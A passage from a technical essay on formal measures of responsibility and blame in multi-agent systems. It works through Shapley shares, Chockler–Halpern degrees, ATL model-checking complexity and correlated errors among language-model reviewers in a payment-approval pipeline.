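An older measure, from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, scores each agent separately instead of dividing responsibility among them. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. The measure uses the original Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, under which each reviewer's pass is a cause by itself. D's degree for the wrong payment is 1, since the harm already depends on D. C and H each have a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to block before the harm depended on them.

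In the actual run, the Banzhaf index, which Triantafyllou and colleagues also study, averages over coalitions instead of orders. Marginal contribution counts only the improvement an agent could have made by itself.

| Method | D | C | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

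The Banzhaf index hands out more blame than there is harm, and marginal contribution repeats the but-for verdict. Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 2, which is no objection, since they measure how close each agent was to being decisive. Votes bring out the difference:

| Result of the vote | Degree of each winning voter | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
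| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |

Each voter on the winning side of the 100–99 election was decisive, but 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for those other voters, suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention work on a version that uses Shapley values. The measure is good for checking redundancy, because a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure.

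Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, add that such a degree depends only on the shortest route to making something decisive. One short route therefore outweighs hundreds of slightly longer ones, whereas the Shapley value counts them all.

Their own method also requires an assumption about how others would have behaved in situations that never arose. Suppose C passes a wrong payment instead of referring it to a supervisor, K, who could have blocked it. If we optimistically assume that K would have blocked it, C's share of responsibility is 1. If we pessimistically assume that K would have released it, only C and K together could have stopped the payment, so each has a share of 1/2. The optimistic assumption seems fairer for assigning responsibility after the event, because it seems hard to justify holding K half responsible for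 a payment K never saw.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, the marksman who has it bears responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each bears blame 1/10. Suppose C believes that one draft in ten is wrong and that H passes half of the drafts it receives. If C passes a draft unread, its degree of blame for a wrong payment is 0.1 × (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 0.075. If C has read the draft and knows it is wrong, its degree of blame is 0.75.

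So C could keep its blame low by never reading anything. Chockler and Halpern's remedy is to assess blame using the beliefs an agent should have had, as a court might with a doctor who neglected to check a patient's blood pressure. That is the right standard for a reviewer whose job is to read drafts, but it comes from the job description, not the causal model. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies both measures to teams whose joint plans fail.

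### Properties that cannot all hold

One might hope to settle on a measure by listing the properties it should have. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, prove that three reasonable properties are incompatible:

- An agent gets the same score for the same action in situations it cannot tell apart.
- An agent gets 0 if its action certainly avoids the harm and any other would certainly have caused it.
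- An agent gets 1 if its action certainly causes the harm and any other would certainly have avoided it.

The proof uses two cars that must both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, but the refund example also works. Suppose C chooses first, unseen by H, and H then picks account 2. H's score must be 1 if C picked account 1 and 0 if C picked account 2. But H can't tell these situations apart, so the two scores must also be equal.

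They compare two solutions. A risk-taking score measures the most that an action could worsen the prospects, across everything the others might do. It gives C and H 1 each, even when their accounts match. A negligence score subtracts the risk that no available action would have avoided, and gives both of them 0, even when their accounts differ. Hiller and colleagues show that, in decisions without chance, any measure that treats indistinguishable situations alike must either leave nobody responsible for some avoidable harms or hold some group responsible whatever it does.

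Mu and Najib's shares avoid the dilemma by giving up the first property. C and H get 1/2 each if the accounts differ and nothing if they match, so H's share depends on something H could not see. That is acceptable in a measure of who contributed to what happened, but too harsh in a measure of fault. The negligence score, which excuses both agents as the dominance test does, is a more sensible measure of fault.

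Hiller and colleagues also combine scores from several decisions. They subtract each score from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. An operator who ignores a warning twice, with a score of 0.9 each time, gets a combined score of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. These scores, too, are not shares of a fixed total.

### What a share means

D's 2/3 is an average over six hypothetical orders in which the agents could commit, all weighted equally. It is not the probability that D caused the harm or the fraction of the harm that D produced. If D actually drafts first, C decides next and H decides last, then using only that order would assign the entire share to C. Equal weights make the result fair between agents in the abstract, but nothing in the payment log supports them.

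The shares also depend on who counts as an agent. If we add the manager M, who chose the lax rule, then D together with any two of M, C and H guarantees the harm. D's share drops to 1/2, and M, C and H have 1/6 each, so M's share comes entirely out of D's. If C and H are two copies of one model, they have 1/3 between them when counted separately, but 1/2 when counted as a single agent with a single strategy. The vendor of the reviewing model would therefore prefer to count the copies separately, while the vendor of D would prefer to count them as one agent.

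Shares also aren't proportional to the size of a contribution. In the river where it takes 120 kg of pollutant to kill the fish, the companies that dumped 100 kg and 60 kg each have a share of 1/2.

An agent's share of responsibility can also differ from what it owes in damages. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/2. But under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine of American tort law, the owner can recover the whole $100 from one child if the other cannot pay. Chockler and Halpern also point out that their measures leave out intentions, which are needed for moral judgement. D has the same 2/3 whether it made up the account number or copied it from a forged invoice that would have fooled anyone.

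Shares are more useful for comparing designs than for punishing agents. For example, moving from the lax rule to the strict one raises each reviewer's share of responsibility for a wrong payment from 1/6 to 1/3, which may be a reason to give the reviewers more time. Firms could also agree in advance to divide losses according to these shares, provided they first agreed on the list of agents, the description of the harm and the probabilities. For a language model, the probabilities are the hardest part, because someone has to estimate them by running the model many times.

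## The cost of checking

Model checking decides whether a formula is true in a given model, such as the payment workflow. Satisfiability checking decides whether a formula is true in at least one model. An investigator who already has a model needs only model checking, but satisfiability matters when someone is writing rules for a workflow that doesn't exist yet. For example, a firm might require that C alone can always block a payment and that H alone can always ensure that it goes through. No workflow can meet both requirements, because coalitions with no members in common can never force contradictory results. A satisfiability checker would detect this conflict before anyone built the system.

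### The ATL algorithm on the payment

This example uses the version where D drafts first and C and H then choose at the same time under the lax rule, and it assumes that everyone sees everything. It has six states: s₀, where D drafts; t, where a wrong draft is waiting; u, where a correct draft is waiting; and, as before, s₁, where a correct payment has gone out; s₂, where nothing has gone out; and s₃, where a wrong payment has gone out, which is the harm.

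The algorithm of Alur and colleagues rests on one operation. Pre(A, Z) is the set of states from which coalition A has a joint action that puts the next state in Z whatever the others do. To find out where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬*harm* is true:

1. Let Z be the set of all states where *harm* is false.
2. Delete from Z every state that is not in Pre(A, Z).
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing. The formula is true at exactly the states that remain.

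| Coalition | Z at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Could it avoid the harm from s₀? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | s₀, t, u, s₁, s₂ | s₀, u, s₁, s₂ | no change | yes |
| C | s₀, t, u, s₁, s₂ | s₀, u, s₁, s₂ | u, s₁, s₂ | no |
| C and H | s₀, t, u, s₁, s₂ | no change | | yes |

For D, the first round deletes t, because D has no action there and a single pass releases the payment. The second round keeps s₀, because D can still move to u by writing a correct draft. For C, the first round also deletes t, because H may pass what C blocks, and the second deletes s₀, because D may write a wrong draft. For C and H together, nothing is deleted, because they can always move from t to s₂.

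Besides giving a yes or no, the algorithm shows the investigator what D should have done. D avoids the harm by always picking an action that keeps the next state among the survivors.

To test whether a coalition could have forced the harm, the algorithm adds states to the set instead of removing them. For D and C, the set starts as {s₃}. The first round adds t, where C can pass the draft, and the second adds s₀, where D can write a wrong one. For formulas with several coalition operators, the algorithm starts with the innermost one and works outwards.

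Alur and colleagues prove that checking a formula takes time proportional to m × l, if the model has m transitions and the formula has length l. The payment model has 13 transitions if agents with nothing to do have a single idle action. A simple program would rescan the whole model in every round. The proof avoids this by turning the model into a two-player game in which one player picks the coalition's joint action and the other replies. Such games can be solved in linear time.

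The algorithm lets outsiders do anything forever, including nothing. If H can leave a payment waiting indefinitely, C cannot guarantee that the firm ever reaches a decision on it. Fairness constraints exclude such runs but make checking slower. A weak constraint requires an agent to eventually take an option that stays open. With w weak constraints, checking time rises to the order of m² × w³ × l. A strong constraint requires an agent to take an option again and again if it keeps reopening. With an unlimited number of strong constraints, the problem probably has no polynomial-time solution.

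### What each language costs

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory they require:

- P: some algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer.
- DP: one NP question combined with one question of the opposite kind ("there is no solution").
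- Δ₂P: polynomial time with repeated calls to a solver for NP problems.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time.
- EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME: exponential and doubly exponential time. NEXPTIME relates to EXPTIME as NP does to P.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A non-elementary problem needs more time than any fixed-height tower of exponentials, and an undecidable problem has no algorithm that answers correctly in every case. Dashes in the table mark combinations that are not used to assign responsibility.

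| Language | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂P-complete | – |
| ATL, imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | – |
| Strategy logic | non-elementary | undecidable |
| Strategy logic, one goal | 2EXPTIME-complete | in 2EXPTIME |
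| Individual STIT, one moment | polynomial in the number of histories | NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents |
| Group STIT, one moment | polynomial in the number of histories | undecidable for three or more agents |
| Causes in structural models, modified definition | DP-complete | – |

The double exponential in the entry for ATL\* comes from the length of the formula. The algorithm has to convert the temporal goal into an automaton that tracks progress towards it, and that automaton can be very large. For any fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. Formulas about responsibility tend to be short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger concern.

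For strategy logic, *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) proves that model checking is non-elementary for the full language but no harder than for ATL\* in the one-goal fragment, where each block of strategy quantifiers governs a single temporal goal. In that fragment, the algorithm can replace reasoning about whole strategies with reasoning about one action at a time. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues found the same contrast for satisfiability in a 2017 paper with the same main title.

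The verdicts expressed earlier in strategy logic ("made it happen", "could have forced avoidance", "would have avoided it with the others fixed") have one goal each, so once the agents' actual strategies are part of the model, they stay in the fragment that is easier to check. The dominance excuse falls outside that fragment. To express that one strategy of C's avoids the harm in every situation where another does, a formula has to compare two outcomes under the same quantifiers, which takes two goals. For the fragment that allows this, *Reasoning About Strategies* places the complexity of checking between doubly exponential and non-elementary.

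The undecidability of group STIT concerns only satisfiability. An investigator who has the eight histories of the payment example can check whether D and C saw to the harm by looking at the two histories their choices leave open.

Causes in structural models are harder to check because of the minimality condition. Confirming that C's pass and H's pass are a cause together requires finding an alternative that avoids the harm, which is an NP question, and then showing that neither pass is a cause by itself, which is a coNP question.

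### Why partial sight and long memory defeat every algorithm

The shrinking-set method chooses actions separately at each state, so it can have H block at t and pass at u even if H cannot tell t from u. With imperfect information, the algorithm must instead choose an agent's whole strategy at once.

If agents have no memory, a strategy is a finite table with one action for each possible observation. An algorithm can guess such a table, delete every transition that contradicts it, and check whether the harm is still reachable. The problem is therefore decidable, though harder than for plain ATL. An agent with 20 possible observations and two actions has 2²⁰, or about a million, such tables.

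If agents remember everything, the table is infinite, because histories can be arbitrarily long. Researchers long cited an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis that the problem is then undecidable. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first published proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine (a simple model of a computer), they construct a three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide in general whether agents 1 and 2 can do this.

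The game has finitely many states, but the tape can grow without limit, so the encoding spreads the tape over the different runs that agent 3 can bring about. After a given number of steps, one possible run represents the first cell, another the second, and so on, with separator runs between them. The longer the game lasts, the more such runs there are.

These runs form a chain in which agent 1 cannot tell a run from its neighbour on one side, and agent 2 cannot tell it from its neighbour on the other. Suppose the head is on the second cell and should move right. In the run for that cell, agent 1 can avoid an error only by playing the action that stands for this move. The separator run next to it looks identical to agent 1, so agent 1 must play the same action there. To avoid an error in the separator run, agent 2 must play the matching action, and must therefore also play it in the run for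 the third cell, which agent 2 cannot distinguish from the separator. This moves the head one cell to the right without either agent ever knowing where it is. If the machine halts, no action avoids the error.

The definition of common knowledge involved the same kind of chain. The strategies are fairly simple to compute, and Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from what the agents cannot see.

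The construction requires a coalition of at least two agents with different information, and a game without a time limit. A single agent with perfect recall does not cause undecidability. Agents with hierarchical information do not cause it either, where hierarchical means that they can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves this for ATL\* and for ATL\* with strategy contexts, the extension that can express all three verdicts. Reviewers C and H have hierarchical information if C reads the whole draft and H reads none of it, but not if C sees only the amount and H sees only the account number.

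A deadline also restores decidability, because it leaves only finitely many histories. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a payment that ends after two rounds, though it can apply to a team of agents that works together indefinitely. Even decidable problems can still be infeasible to solve. An agent that makes one of two observations at each of ten steps can face 2,046 different histories. If it has two actions to choose from after each history, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ strategies, a number with over 600 digits.

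### Polynomial in what?

Checking can be slow even when its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, because the model can grow exponentially with the number of agents. This problem is known as state explosion. If ten agents have ten local states each, the system has up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, global states. With two actions per agent, each state has 1,024 joint actions, which gives about ten trillion transitions. A program that processed 100 million transitions a second would need more than a day to evaluate a single coalition operator. Adding an eleventh agent of the same kind would multiply the number of transitions by 20.

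People describe each agent separately instead of writing out such a model by hand, and they give the rule that combines the agents' actions in a line or two, such as "the payment goes out unless every reviewer blocks it". With 30 reviewers, this rule covers about a billion joint actions at a single state. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, showed that with compact rules of this kind and no fixed limit on the number of agents, ATL model checking is complete for Δ₃P, one level above Δ₂P. Each application of Pre involves deciding whether the coalition has actions that, combined with any actions of the others, lead to a safe state under the rule. This takes a search when the rule is compact, instead of a lookup in the full table.

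If the states are also described compactly, for instance when each agent is a small program with its own variables, ATL model checking becomes EXPTIME-complete. ATL satisfiability has the same complexity, so already having a model no longer makes the problem easier in the worst case.

Where possible, symbolic model checkers represent a set of states by a Boolean formula instead of listing the states. The formula is usually stored as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. For example, the formula for "no wrong payment has gone out" is short even if it covers billions of states. Alur and colleagues show how to compute Pre directly on such formulas, and the MOCHA tool implements this. How much this saves depends on how regular the system is, and the worst-case complexity is unchanged.

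### Searching for the responsible groups

The definitions of group responsibility also require a group to be minimal, so checking one coalition is not enough. Ten agents form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and 30 agents form more than a billion.

Under the plain strategic test, adding members to a group never reduces what it can force, so confirming that a group is minimal only requires testing it with each member removed in turn. A group of ten needs eleven checks at each state of the run, one for the whole group and ten for the groups of nine. Listing all the minimal groups can still take very long because there may be very many. If a payment needs 11 passes from a panel of 20, any ten reviewers can stop it together but no nine can, so there are 184,756 minimal groups.

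The shortcut fails for the definition by Gladyshev and colleagues, which requires every member of the group to know which joint action is safe. A group that passes this test can fail it after gaining a member who knows less. A trio and one of its members alone may therefore both pass while all three pairs within the trio fail. Showing that the trio is minimal requires checking every smaller group.

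The main result on cost is that model checking takes time proportional to |M| × |φ|, the size of the model times the length of the formula. But the language has no quantifiers over groups or joint actions, so "there is a joint action" and "no smaller group" each abbreviate a list of alternatives that grows exponentially with the size of the team. For a group of ten agents with two actions each, the formula has to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, because each agent is either outside the subgroup under consideration or in it with one of two actions. Satisfiability for the logic is also proved to be decidable.

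Mu and Najib show that model checking for their logic of responsibility shares is in PSPACE, so it needs only polynomial memory. Their algorithm can still take exponential time, because to compute one agent's share it goes through every coalition of the other agents and calculates two minimum probabilities of harm for each. Each calculation takes polynomial time, and the algorithm saves memory by keeping only a running total. For a team of 20, it must go through 524,288 coalitions to compute one agent's share. The PSPACE result is an upper bound, so a faster method may exist.

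The accountability procedure of Yazdanpanah and colleagues is much faster because it considers only teams that were given the task. Its running time is proportional to the length of the run, the number of those teams, the size of the model and the length of the formula. The vaccination example has only two such teams. Computing each member's share then takes linear time. This gives a firm with many agents a practical reason to record who has which task, apart from any view about blame.

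Jiang and Naumov studied how computationally hard it is to find responsibility gaps and diffusion before anything has gone wrong. In their mechanisms, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a Boolean formula specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. They use the complexity classes Π₂ and Π₃, which are defined by how often a question switches between "for all" and "there is".

- Diffusion occurs if there is a harmful run in which two agents each had an action that would have prevented the harm for all later choices. To be free of diffusion, a mechanism must satisfy the negation, which has the form "for all … there is …". This problem is Π₂-complete.
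- A gap occurs if there is a harmful run in which, for all agents and all their alternative actions, there is some continuation that still leads to harm. The negation has one more switch, and checking that a mechanism is free of gaps is Π₃-complete.

Ruling out both gaps and diffusion is Π₂-complete, which is, surprisingly, easier than ruling out gaps alone. All three results assume a compact formula. Given the whole decision tree instead, Shi's method finds gaps in polynomial time, but the tree for 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion branches.

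### What tools can handle

Model checkers exist for many of these languages, including MCMAS for multi-agent systems with knowledge and PRISM-games for games with chance. Natural strategies, the short lists of rules that a reviewer could follow, are harder to check because there are so many candidates. If k is the limit on a strategy's complexity, Aruta and colleagues put the number of strategies without memory at up to the order of (p + b)^(k²) × a^k, where p is the number of atoms, b the number of Boolean connectives and a the number of actions. With three atoms, three connectives and two actions, this gives about 80 million for k = 3 and about 45 trillion for k = 4. The strategy that let C and H handle every draft correctly had a complexity of 3.

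For a fixed k, the problem is again in P, but the constant includes this enormous number. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂P-complete. For strategies with memory, the upper bounds are Δ₂P for a fixed k and PSPACE if k is part of the input.

Aruta and colleagues compare NatSTV, which searches these strategies exhaustively, with their own tool, which pairs the language model Qwen3-32B with a model checker.

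| Tool | States | Agents in the coalition | Limit k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
| Language model and checker | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Language model and checker | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Language model and checker | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

Exhaustive search is far quicker on the smallest model but fails at 14 states, while the other tool's time barely grows. Even a 50-state model is tiny compared with the system of ten agents with ten local states each, which is up to 200 million times larger. The whole system model also has to fit into the language model's prompt.

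The language-model tool was 92% accurate on 1,411 test cases. In 41 of these, the model produced a strategy that the checker rejected, and in 72 it found none although one might have existed. Another 51 cases, in which the model ran out of space for its answer, were left out, and counting them as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%. The model, Qwen3-32B, is small by current standards and ran on a single graphics card, so stronger models may well do better.

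Another way to save work is to simplify the problem, for example by merging states that differ only in ways that don't matter. If the ten agents with ten local states each are identical copies, we only need to count how many are in each local state, which reduces ten billion states to 92,378. Testing what a coalition of three could do requires separate counts for its members and the outsiders, which gives about 2.5 million states. Because these counts don't record which copy did what, they can help with the strategic test but not with the but-for test for a particular copy.

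Limiting memory also helps because it makes the undecidable problem decidable. If a coalition can avoid the harm without memory, it can also do so with memory, but the reverse does not follow. Assuming perfect information, by contrast, can overestimate what a coalition can do. If plain ATL shows that a coalition could not have avoided the harm even with perfect information, then it could not have done so with less. Jamroga and colleagues use this as an upper bound on ability and pair it with a lower bound that also takes less computation than the exact answer. When the two bounds agree, they give the exact answer.

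If a language model proposes a strategy and a checker confirms it, that proves the reviewers could have stopped the payment, however the model came up with the strategy. The reviewers cannot use the model's failure to find a strategy as an excuse, because one may still exist. To show that they were unable to stop the payment, they need an exhaustive search or the perfect-information test.

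## Formal models of learned policies

Every algorithm for checking responsibility needs a complete formal model as input. In the payment example, the model was given as a few states, two actions for each agent, and a table of eight results. A pipeline of language models has only prompts, code and a log, so somebody has to define the states, actions and transitions, and the verdict on responsibility can depend on how they do it.

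### From messages to actions

Taken literally, a language model's actions are the texts it can write. It builds these from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and 10¹⁰⁰ of only 20 tokens. State explosion comes from combining many agents, but here even one agent has too many possible actions to list for a single move.

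Modellers therefore group messages into a few kinds. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, use five types of message for agents that negotiate: offer, counter-offer, accept, reject and disclose. In the payment example, C can likewise only pass or block. The analysis ignores any differences between messages in the same group. For example, D's draft might include the sentence "the supplier confirmed this account by phone". A model with a single action for writing a wrong draft treats drafts with and without this sentence alike, although C might pass one and block the other. A modeller who suspects this can split the action in two, but has no general way of knowing when to stop splitting.

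Defining states raises a similar problem. A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next, such as the text each agent has received, the shared memory and the available tools. The modeller also has to decide which states an agent can tell apart. Two drafts that differ in one digit of an account number give C different inputs, so formally C can distinguish them, but the indistinguishability relation cannot represent whether C would ever react to that digit.

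The information an agent relies on can also change while the agent is working. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) divides each operation into reading, generating and writing, because generating can take seconds or minutes. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, the user changes the date to 21 June while the agent is composing its request, and the agent books a flight for the 14th. Similarly, D could change an account number while C is still reviewing the draft, so that C's pass applies to a version C never saw. A model in which C reads and passes the draft in a single step cannot represent this.

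Transitions are easiest to supply when ordinary code, rather than a language model, decides what happens next. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes an agent that has to fetch a list of web pages and write a report. If a language model runs the loop, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. The formal model then has to represent this language model as a separate agent, with an action for every step it might call next.

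### Three meanings of "could have acted otherwise"

Suppose C is a language model and passes a wrong payment. "C could have blocked it" has at least three readings:

- The interface reading: the software allowed C to block.
- The policy reading: the model, exactly as deployed, had some probability of blocking this draft.
- The design reading: another prompt, model or training process would have produced a C that blocked it.

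ATL uses the interface reading. Its strategies are functions from histories to available actions, whether or not the trained model would ever follow them. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) makes this explicit with a "protocol function" that lists the actions open to each agent in each situation. In its main example, neural networks advise two pilots, who choose among the accelerations that the protocol permits. The networks themselves have no alternatives. The interface reading is the right one for asking whether a firm gave its reviewer a working block button, but it also implies that a program that passes everything "could have blocked".

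The policy reading depends on how the deployed model behaves. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a probability distribution over answers to a given input. The underlying model, the instructions, the reasoning settings and the surrounding software together determine that distribution. If the software always picks the most likely token (a temperature of zero), C should give the same answer every time, so a C that passed this draft could not have blocked it. Khalaf and colleagues note that few users choose this setting, and Khan adds that the output can vary even at this setting.

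At ordinary sampling settings, the opposite problem arises. Random sampling usually leaves a little probability for many continuations, so nearly every permitted action is possible. A reviewer that would block this draft once in a million runs could have blocked it only in a very weak sense. The policy reading is therefore informative only when it includes the action's probability.

An auction in Albayaydh and Zhao shows how far the two readings can diverge. In this auction, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do. Both language models tested could bid this amount. In 30 trials each, one always did, while the other usually came close but bid the exact amount in only 3.3% of trials. A proof that an agent has a good strategy is therefore poor evidence that a particular model will follow it.

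Mu and Najib mix the two readings when they define shares of responsibility, because they compare the risk from the agents' actual policies with the lowest risk that any available strategies could have achieved. A language model can therefore receive a share for failing to follow a strategy it would never have followed.

Anyone who agrees with Porter and colleagues that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise will want to use the design reading for questions of blame, because on that reading the alternative was available to someone other than the AI system.

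### Developers and deployers as agents

Suppose D and C are frozen policies with no choices left. If nobody takes their place in the model, H is the only agent. Under the lax release rule, C's pass releases the wrong payment whatever H does, so nobody could have prevented the harm. Under the strict rule, H alone could have prevented it and so bears all the responsibility, a pure case of the moral crumple zone.

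The extended example adds V, the vendor that trained D, and P, the engineer who wrote C's prompt. V chose hasty training, which produced a wrong draft from this invoice. Careful training would have produced a correct one. P chose a lenient prompt, which makes C pass everything, over a strict one that would have made C block wrong drafts. H passed the payment, and the lax rule applied. The groups that could have prevented the harm are {V} and {P, H}, with V taking D's place and P taking C's.

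The choice of which agents to list can change who is held responsible. If V supplied both models and wrote C's prompt, V alone made the harm unavoidable and could have prevented it. H then belongs to no minimal group, and H's Shapley share falls from 1/6 to zero, although H acted exactly as before. H is also excluded if P could have chosen not to deploy the pipeline, because P could then have prevented every harm it causes, just as a reviewer can by blocking everything.

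| Agents in the model (lax rule) | Minimal groups that could have prevented the harm | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, H | {D}, {C, H} | D 2/3, C 1/6, H 1/6 |
| H only, with D and C fixed | none | none |
| V, P, H | {V}, {P, H} | V 2/3, P 1/6, H 1/6 |
| V (responsible for both models), H | {V} | V 1, H 0 |
| V, P, H, where P could have declined to deploy | {V}, {P} | V 1/2, P 1/2, H 0 |

All this assumes that training and prompts determine what a model does on a given invoice. More realistically, they change the odds. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong after hasty training and 1% after careful training, and C passes every wrong draft with the lenient prompt but only 10% of them with the strict one. Even if V, P and H all do their best, a wrong payment goes out with probability 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Because no group can rule out a wrong payment, nobody is responsible under the strategic test.

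The risk-based shares still work. The actual risk is 5%, of which better choices could have removed 4.9 percentage points. V's hasty training adds 0.4 points to the unavoidable risk if V commits before the others, which happens in a third of the orders, and 4 points otherwise. V's share is therefore ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅔ × 4 = 2.8 points, which leaves 1.05 each for P and H. Risk seems a fairer basis for judging a vendor than any single payment. V trained D before anyone had seen this invoice, so it could have known that careful training lowers the error rate, but not how to get this invoice right.

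Developers also decide which options exist. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who adds a drafting step to an email workflow but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so ordinary messages silently get stuck. If a developer forgets to connect C to H in the payment pipeline, H never sees the draft. On the interface reading, H could not have done anything, and the developer was the only person with an alternative.

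### Which way a simplified model errs

Nobody can model a language model exactly, so it matters whether a simplification makes a verdict too harsh or too lenient. The direction of the error follows from ATL's worst-case test. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (2023) states that, under this test, agents outside the coalition may take any action in their repertoire.

If the modeller gives an outsider more actions than it really has, the model contains extra runs in which the coalition's strategy has to succeed. A strategy that succeeds in every run in the model also succeeds in the runs that can really happen. But giving a coalition member extra actions adds strategies, and the one that succeeds may be one the member cannot follow.

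| Extra behaviour granted to | "They could have prevented it" | "They could not have prevented it" |
|---|---|---|
| agents outside the coalition | reliable | may be false |
| members of the coalition | may be false | reliable |

To test whether C and H could have stopped a wrong payment, a model can let D write any draft. If C and H can stop every possible draft, they can stop every draft the real D would write. But if the model also gives C the action "block if the account number is false" when C has no access to the supplier's records, the model would wrongly imply that C and H can both stop wrong payments and release correct ones.

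An agent can be outside one coalition and inside another, so generous assumptions about what D can do are safe when testing {C, H} but not when testing {D}. An investigator therefore needs a generous description of each learned policy for when it is an outsider, and a strict one, limited to behaviour it can reliably produce, for when it is a member. Similarly, if the model groups a thousand different messages as "warn H", it should count C's warning as effective only if all thousand would work, unless C can reliably pick one that does.

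Nested formulas are harder still. The formula [M][C]¬*harm* means that M gives C the power to avoid the harm. C is outside the choosing group in the first step, when M chooses, and inside it in the second. Extra behaviour for C in both steps can change the verdict from true to false or from false to true.

Treating a language model as able to write anything makes the strategic test even more lenient towards everyone else. H can always say that C might have released the payment anyway, even if C has never done so against H's advice.

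### Do language models fail independently?

STIT logic and concurrent game structures both assume that every combination of agents' choices is possible. Suppose a firm replaces H with a second language model. The assumption still holds on the interface reading, since each model has both buttons available, but it can fail on the policy reading. Two copies of one model at temperature zero, given the same prompt and the same draft, should always agree, so one should never pass the draft while the other blocks it.

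Khalaf and colleagues directly tested whether models that answer at random do so independently of one another. They ran eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts about the safety of chatbot responses. Within a prompt, the correlations between two classifiers' answers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, and only one of the 20 prompts showed significant dependence, about what chance would produce. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69, because the same prompts tended to be difficult for different classifiers.

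Other studies confirm that different models share errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
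- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between 15 models' errors on estimation questions, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.

Buying the two reviewers from different companies may not help much. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more shared errors between models from the same company, but the study of small models found no clear difference between related and unrelated ones. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem. A reviewer can share errors with the drafting agent, D, too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so a reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as D will pass them.

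Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of wrong drafts. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong drafts. With a correlation of 0.7 between their misses, both miss 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.3%. Under the strict release rule, a wrong payment goes out only if both reviewers pass it, so the second reviewer helps far less than the firm might expect. Under the lax rule, where one pass is enough, correlation reduces the share of wrong drafts that go out from 19% to 12.7%.

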